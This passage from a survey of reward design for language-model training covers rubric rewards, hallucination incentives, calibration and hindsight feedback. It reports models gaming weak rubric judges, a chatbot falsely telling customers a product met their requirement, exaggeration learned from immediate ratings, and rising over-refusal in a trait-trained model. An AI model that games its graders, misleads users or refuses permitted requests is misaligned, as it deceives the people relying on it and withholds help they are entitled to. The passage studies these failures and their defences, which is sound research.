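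As with hand-written loss terms, the developer chooses the criteria, and anyone can read and dispute them. But the criteria are written in ordinary language, so they can cover things that no formula measures, such as whether an answer addresses the user's real worry. A judge, which in training is usually another language model, then decides whether each answer meets the criteria, and its mistakes become part of the reward.

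### Principles applied by a model judge

Researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The model writes a response, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. They then show pairs of responses to a model judge, which picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the raters' choices in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the judge gives a probability of $j$ that response 1 is better, the loss on that pair is

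$$-\,j\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)\;-\;(1-j)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

The rest of the training works as in RLHF. The original project used this method for harmlessness, but the loss is the same for any principle a judge can apply.

Principles can be short. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) cites a follow-up in which the single principle "do what's best for humanity" covered some of the problems that developers would otherwise have listed one by one. It also cites 2026 work at Anthropic in which documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved a model more than demonstrations alone.

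Anthropic now publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Both describe how a model should help and what it should refuse. Such a document changes a model only if someone trains or tests the model against it, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI has since built evaluations to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

### Rubrics with weighted items

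A constitution applies to every prompt, whereas a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Each item $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge decides whether the response meets it ($c_k = 1$) or not ($c_k = 0$). The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) label each rubric item as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by not making the mistake. Here is a short rubric of this kind for the user who wants to quit their job and start the meal-kit business. The evasive reply suggests a trial and cheaper advertising but never mentions that the business loses money on every customer.

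| Criterion | Weight | Critical reply | Encouraging reply | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that each customer loses £15 | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Proposes a small trial before resigning | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests a cheaper way to find customers | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids calling the plan sound | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | 2.9 in total | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 0 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

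The encouraging reply would probably have received a thumbs-up, but it scores zero here. However, the evasive reply gets two-thirds of the marks even though it omits the fact the user most needs. A blank reply would score 0.31 because it doesn't call the plan sound.

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand would be slow, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, guided by reference answers. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up scores for individual items by a fixed formula.

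The medical models were tested on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's unaided ratings. A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing, to compare rubrics from different authors.

| Training | HealthBench score |
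|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than grading against a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. The result for model-written rubrics is more useful because it suggests that a developer with good reference answers doesn't need rubrics from experts. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse in the main experiments because it missed what each prompt required.

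HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests. The rubric-trained science models also did better on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms, which is better evidence that they had learned more than how to get high scores from the judge.

### Checking the answer automatically

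When a question has a known answer, the rubric can shrink to one item that a program checks:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gunjal and colleagues point out that the verifiable reward is the rubric formula with a single item of weight 1. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response, so flattery and length can't affect it.

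It also gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria against spurious reasoning steps. The survey also describes a project in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

### Training for beneficial traits at OpenAI

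Jagadeesh and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested whether criteria for good behaviour could improve a model well beyond the situations they were written for. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, planning for what could go wrong, and recognising the user's actual state and constraints. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait across 12 domains, from medicine to creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and which failures to avoid.

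The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built separately, on topics such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well in ways that don't serve the purpose of the task), health and mental health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The new model did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

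The most informative comparison is with a control model, which the researchers trained on the same conversations but rewarded for generic helpfulness and instruction-following. The control showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the gain came from the reward criteria, not the conversations. This doesn't show that the control was less helpful to its users, because most of the evaluations measure honesty, safety and similar qualities, which are close to the traits.

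The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2%). Some prompts in those evaluations ask for things a model should refuse, but refusals rose in everyday chat as well, from 1.5% to 2.7%. The extra refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

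OpenAI chose the traits, trained the models and ran the tests, and many of the evaluations are internal, so outsiders can't easily repeat the study. The researchers were concerned that the model might simply have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real conversations, which makes them harder to recognise as tests, and the model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, which is probably a better guide than 9.1 to what users would notice.

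### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can learn the wrong thing from even a simple, accurate criterion. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Confident, plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

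Pretraining causes some of these errors because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. They argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

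Under that scheme, guessing always pays. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, so it earns 0.003 points on average, which is still more than the zero for admitting ignorance. The remedy is to charge a penalty $c$ for wrong answers. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q - c\,(1-q) = (1+c)\,q - c$$

Saying "I don't know" still earns 0, so answering pays only when

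$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold in their text, but their own formula gives 3.)

They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers with a rubric and may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much if the main benchmarks all continue to reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

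Putting the penalty into training is harder than the formula suggests. Many developers use GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong and the other half say "I don't know". A penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives −9 and 0, but both pairs become −1 and +1 after rescaling, so the size of the penalty makes no difference here.

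*KARL* (2026) describes a problem that follows from this. Early in training, when the model rarely gets hard questions right, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in those groups, however small its reward, so the model may learn to abstain every time. All its responses then earn the same reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. *KARL* addresses this by letting the model explore what it can answer first and adjust its abstentions later. More encouragingly, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

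### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A user often wants the model's best guess along with an honest indication of how far to trust it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting and other fields. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports full confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it reports 0.6, it averages 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right averages at most $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

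Not every measure of calibration has this property. If we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.5, scores $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, scores 0. The model would then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

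Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
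|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, it made the model's confidence more reliable than before, while right-or-wrong training made it less reliable. An average gap of 21 points is still large for someone deciding whether to act on an answer.

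Models in use still tend to give wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been misled.

### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

A rubric has many more items than an answer key, so it offers more ways to score well without helping. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed their method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with one judge, then checked the results with a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

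One training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The other was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
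|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% at first, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent improvement came from the judge's mistakes. The judge accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim the response never made, or gave credit for discussing the right topic without stating the required fact. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

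Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their GPQA results don't depend on its ratings of answer quality, but their HealthBench gains may partly reflect its mistakes.

Even with a better judge, the rubric may leave out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

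The rubrics' content is a likely reason. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, whereas the facts it should contain are easy to list. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" items to 42.5%, but the share of the others they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

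The researchers trained each model only once and did not change the balance of the rubrics to confirm that it was the cause. The judgments made without a rubric also came from language models, which may penalize long answers more than a patient would. Still, the same judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers, and the two conclusions can't both be right about overall quality. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training, but this doesn't settle the matter, because 76.1% of HealthBench's own weight rewards answers for including something.

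### Defences against gaming

Using a stronger judge is the simplest defence, but it costs more, which is one reason developers use weak ones. Developers can also stop training early if they know when to stop, but the weak judge's score couldn't show them because it kept rising until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a measure that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. It closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of them.

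Other defences change how the rubric produces a score. The evasive reply benefited because easy items can make up for missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes fixing this by grouping criteria that must all be met. If the meal-kit rubric gave its 1.7 points for the loss and the trial only to replies that included both, the evasive reply would fall from 0.66 to 0.41, while the critical reply would keep its 0.90. However, a model that meets only half of a group's criteria would get no credit for its progress.

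*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. To test for gaming, it compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family on unfamiliar prompts. It also checks that the model still improves on the full rubric, since a method could appear to prevent gaming merely by slowing training.

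But dropping rubric items can't supply missing ones, so *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria or updating the rubric as the model changes. They cite an earlier project in which models wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores from the judge, and the developers added criteria against doing so. Developers can write such a criterion only after noticing the behavior, so a model tends to exploit a gap in the rubric before they close it.

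To find out which defences work, researchers need cases where they know what the model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a known bias and look for the point when the model starts to exploit it. They also tried using an AI agent to detect that point from the training logs. Detection is harder outside the laboratory, where judges have several biases at once.

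### Whose criteria

Even with better judges and fuller rubrics, someone has to decide what belongs in a rubric, and that person may want something different from the user. The encouraging reply scored 0 on the meal-kit rubric, yet the user who followed it was later glad to have tried. Someone who cared more about courage than savings would have written a rubric that scored the replies differently.

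OpenAI's traits raise the same difficulty. On its evaluation of emotional reliance, the trait-trained model scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.825 for the baseline, and refused 40% of the time instead of 7%. Whoever wrote the criteria presumably counts this as an improvement. A lonely person who wanted to talk might disagree, and the evaluation doesn't record their opinion.

One reply is that the criteria are at least public, or can be, so people who disagree with them know what to object to. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their traits are only a starting point, and write that the choice of values should draw on public deliberation and democratic input. But deliberation produces one set of criteria for everyone, and most users have more specific needs.

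It is better to let users set the criterion where possible. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the users, and they propose stating the required confidence in the prompt. For example, a user checking a drug dose might want the model to answer only if it is at least 95% confident, while 50% might be enough for a user settling a casual argument.

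Earlier attempts to train one model to follow such instructions failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to the rescaling in GRPO, which hid the size of the penalty. They removed the division by the standard deviation and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties wouldn't dominate training. Raising the target in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 then increased their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%.

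A confidence threshold is unusually easy for a user to specify because it is one number with a clear meaning. Few people could write a rubric for advice about a business they have never run, and the writing-assistant study found that people misjudge what they want even from help with an email. Rubric authors may know the subject better than the user does, but like InstructGPT's raters, they usually see only the prompt, which often leaves out the user's circumstances.

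## Helpfulness as how the user fares later

People usually ask for advice because they intend to act on it, and neither a rating nor a rubric records how that goes. A developer can instead score advice by its results. On this view, advice is good if it turns out well for the person who took it, so the reward should wait for the consequences or estimate them:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t u_t \;\Big|\; x, y\Big]$$

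Here $u_t$ measures how well things go for the user $t$ months after response $y$, and $N$ is how many months ahead the developer looks. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later months count less. The expectation averages over everything that could happen, including chance events.

If $u_t$ tracks the meal-kit founder's savings, the encouraging reply gets no reward for pleasing the founder, and its reward falls as the savings shrink. This objective can capture two of the four senses of what users value. Here it captures measured outcome, and it would capture hindsight judgement if $u_t$ were the user's own later assessment.

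### Showing the consequences before asking for feedback

Real consequences take time to appear, and giving people bad advice to record the results would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works like RLHF, except that evaluators see the simulated consequences before giving feedback.

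Their main setting is an online shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see eight features of each product, some of them listed as unspecified, while the customer has to ask about them. Training data comes from four steps:

1. A language model (Llama-3.1-70B) plays a customer and talks to the chatbots of two stores.
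2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The same language model, still playing the customer, says which store gave better service.

The baseline, which stands in for ordinary RLHF, skips the third step. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and trained small Llama models on them, using either DPO or PPO with a reward model.

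They also computed the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 had 8K resolution, and a third, at $1,010, had no listed resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

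The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback given | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have scored 0, so the chatbots with the most satisfied customers did more harm than good. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction also rose while utility fell for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

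### What happened when people learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two chatbots. They could ask about the required feature and the price, and saw replies the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

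| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After buyers learned what they had bought, the conventionally trained chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other's barely changed.

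The test was easy for hindsight because the purchases were imaginary, the requirement was fixed in advance, and the outcome took only minutes to arrive. The conventional model had also learned from a language model's judgments of satisfaction, not people's. To check this substitute, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample. Because that chatbot had no other reward to restrain it, the size of the drop is weak evidence about commercial assistants, whose developers mix many rewards.

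### Why a rating based on a prediction invites distortion

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself is one of the things that prediction rests on. Let $a_y$ be what the user does after reading response $y$, $s$ the facts about the world that decide the result, and $U$ the benefit. Let $b_y$ be the user's beliefs about $s$ after reading the response, and $P$ the simulator's probabilities for $s$. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

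$$\text{before: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_y}\big[U(s,a_y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,a_y)\big]$$

The response affects the first quantity through both what the user does and what the user expects, but it affects the second only through what the user does.

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of suiting the customer, and its benefit is 1 if it suits them and −1 if it doesn't.

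| Reply | Customer's belief | Decision | Benefit the customer expects | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Exaggeration scores 0.8 higher than honesty in feedback given before the outcome, and 0.4 lower in feedback given afterwards. Training reinforces whichever replies score higher, so a model can learn to exaggerate without any intention to deceive.

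Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator doesn't revive this incentive, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, as long as developers keep the chatbot's reply out of the simulator's information about the world. But the simulator still rewards bad advice wherever its errors are large enough. If it puts the chance at 40%, the exaggerated reply scores −0.2 and the honest reply still scores higher. At 60%, the exaggerated reply scores +0.2, and training rewards it. In the shop, using the seven-billion-parameter chatbot itself as the simulator lowered true utility under PPO only from 0.18 to 0.12.

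Hindsight also covers only what the evaluator sees. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The buyer would have found that it met the requirement and had no way of learning about the cheaper one. When the researchers revealed everything about all the products, satisfaction and utility moved closer together, but real buyers rarely learn that much.

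The same applies to time. After $n$ months of observation, later consequences can account for at most $\gamma^n$ of the largest possible difference between two responses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 28% after one year and 8% after two.

### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Some consequences arrive within the conversation. If a reply rests on a wrong guess about what the user wants, they will spend the next few turns correcting it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score each reply by how the whole conversation goes:

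$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h,\, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation before it, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has this goal, and it continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The researchers do this several times for each candidate reply and average the scores. The score of a conversation is

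$$R^* \approx \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

The second term penalizes text the user has to read and write, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The researchers then train with PPO, or with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

In one test, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model that judged only the immediate reply rated the code as more helpful. The questions scored much higher when the evaluation included two or three further simulated turns, because they led to code that worked.

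The trained model is an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table compares the original, the original with a prompt telling it to be proactive, and one of the trained versions. (BLEU measures overlap with a target document.)

| Measure | Original | Proactive prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
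| Interactivity, document task | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% gain in task performance, which is an average of relative improvements. The absolute gains over the prompted model are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity rose far more, but the reward includes an engagement rating, so this mainly shows that training increased what it rewarded.

The habit of asking carried over to a new set of questions, where the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it now often asks unnecessarily too, and answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separately measures whether a model chooses correctly between asking and answering and whether its final answer is right. It finds that the final answer remains the bottleneck.

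In one study, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The time saving is real, but the ratings still measure momentary approval. Participants gave them as soon as they finished the document, and nobody checked later whether a personal statement got its writer a place.

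### Assistance games

Asking questions pays off in *CollabLLM* because the simulated user knows something that the model doesn't. Assistance games, which date from papers of 2014 and 2016, make this the starting point. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows its parameters $\theta$, which describe the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity to maximise as

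$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the assistant's actions. The assistant gains nothing by winning approval, since the reward depends on $\theta$ and not on feedback. It gains by finding out what $\theta$ is, whether by asking, by watching or by noticing corrections.

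The researchers tested the idea in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. PPO learned to build almost nothing, because guesses about an unknown house are usually wrong. The researchers' algorithm separately predicts the house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan. Simulated builders needed 245 actions alone, 241 with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and 179 with the new assistant. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

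Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a version for language models. The actions would be messages, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation completed it. This setup is close to *CollabLLM*'s. It also weakens the claim about approval, because the reward would again be a judge's opinion, although the judge would know the task.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply assistance games to language models without training them. Their system lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

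Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the system should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake, and doing so subtracts only 0.1, acting first is worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$. The system should therefore ask before sending an email, which can't be taken back, but start a draft without asking because the user can easily correct it.

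On a set of household tasks, the system satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, the users were simulated, and because no training took place, the results don't show how an assistance game would work as a training objective for a language model.

### Rewarding the user's ability to act

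An assistant might help without identifying the user's goal at all. Empowerment is the influence that a person's actions have over what happens next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, measure it as the mutual information between the person's next action $a$ and the future $s^+$, given the present state $s$:

$$I(a;\, s^+ \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s^+, s)$$

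$H$ is entropy, or unpredictability. If a person has four equally likely options that lead to four different futures, their empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same future, it is zero.

Their application is code completion. When a programmer types routine code, each token is easy to predict and so carries little influence. The assistant should write that part and stop where a real choice begins. The researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and find the longest continuation that a language model considers predictable:

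$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

The method fine-tunes the assistant to write those $i^*$ tokens and no more. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must keep a total probability above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs no ratings or reward model.

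When a language model acted as the programmer, an eight-billion-parameter assistant trained in this way more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative on competition problems. Eighteen people then compared it with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They preferred the trained model 78% of the time, accepted more of its suggestions (8.1% compared with 6.2%), and deleted less of what they accepted. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether these people solved more problems. All the tests used competitive programming, and a language model wrote the training programs.

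The algorithm also simplifies the idea considerably by estimating only the first term of the formula, which is an upper limit on empowerment. A variable name can be as hard to predict as a choice of method, so the assistant would leave both to the programmer, even though only the method affects whether the program works.

### A proposal for a well-being mode

Shopping, essays and code have outcomes that most people would agree on. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to extend the approach to relationships, moral questions and hard decisions, where they think approval is least reliable. They point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly for being willing to say unwelcome things. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain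 the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

Users of the mode would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Providers would publish what each mode is optimised for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

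Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks delays the user in looking honestly at the situation. Rating each reply on its own would not penalise this pattern. Anderson and colleagues describe, in order of cost, three training signals that could.

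The method that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The next is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. The method that takes the most resources is to compare whole conversations by their results, ranking those that ended in less regret higher.

The second signal addresses what reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions deserves the credit for a late result. One standard technique adds to each reply's reward the change in the predicted outcome $\Phi$:

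$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50 after the first reply and falls to 0.45 after the second. The user later reports success, worth 1, which replaces the prediction because the episode is over. The rewards are the successive changes, +0.10, −0.05 and +0.55. They add up to 0.60, the outcome minus the starting prediction. If the user had reported failure, the total would have been −0.40. Since the starting prediction is the same whatever the assistant says, a poor predictor can credit the wrong reply but can't change which conversation scores best overall. This holds only if the real outcome is eventually reported. If the developer trains on the prediction alone, it becomes another proxy. The technique also doesn't settle what counts as a good outcome.

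The paper presents no trained model or experiment, so its claim that such a mode would help people is untested. It also argues that a product feature such as a coach setting isn't enough on its own, because training the model for approval would keep working against it. That is plausible, but nobody has yet compared a trained mode with a well-written prompt.

### Simulated users and real outcomes

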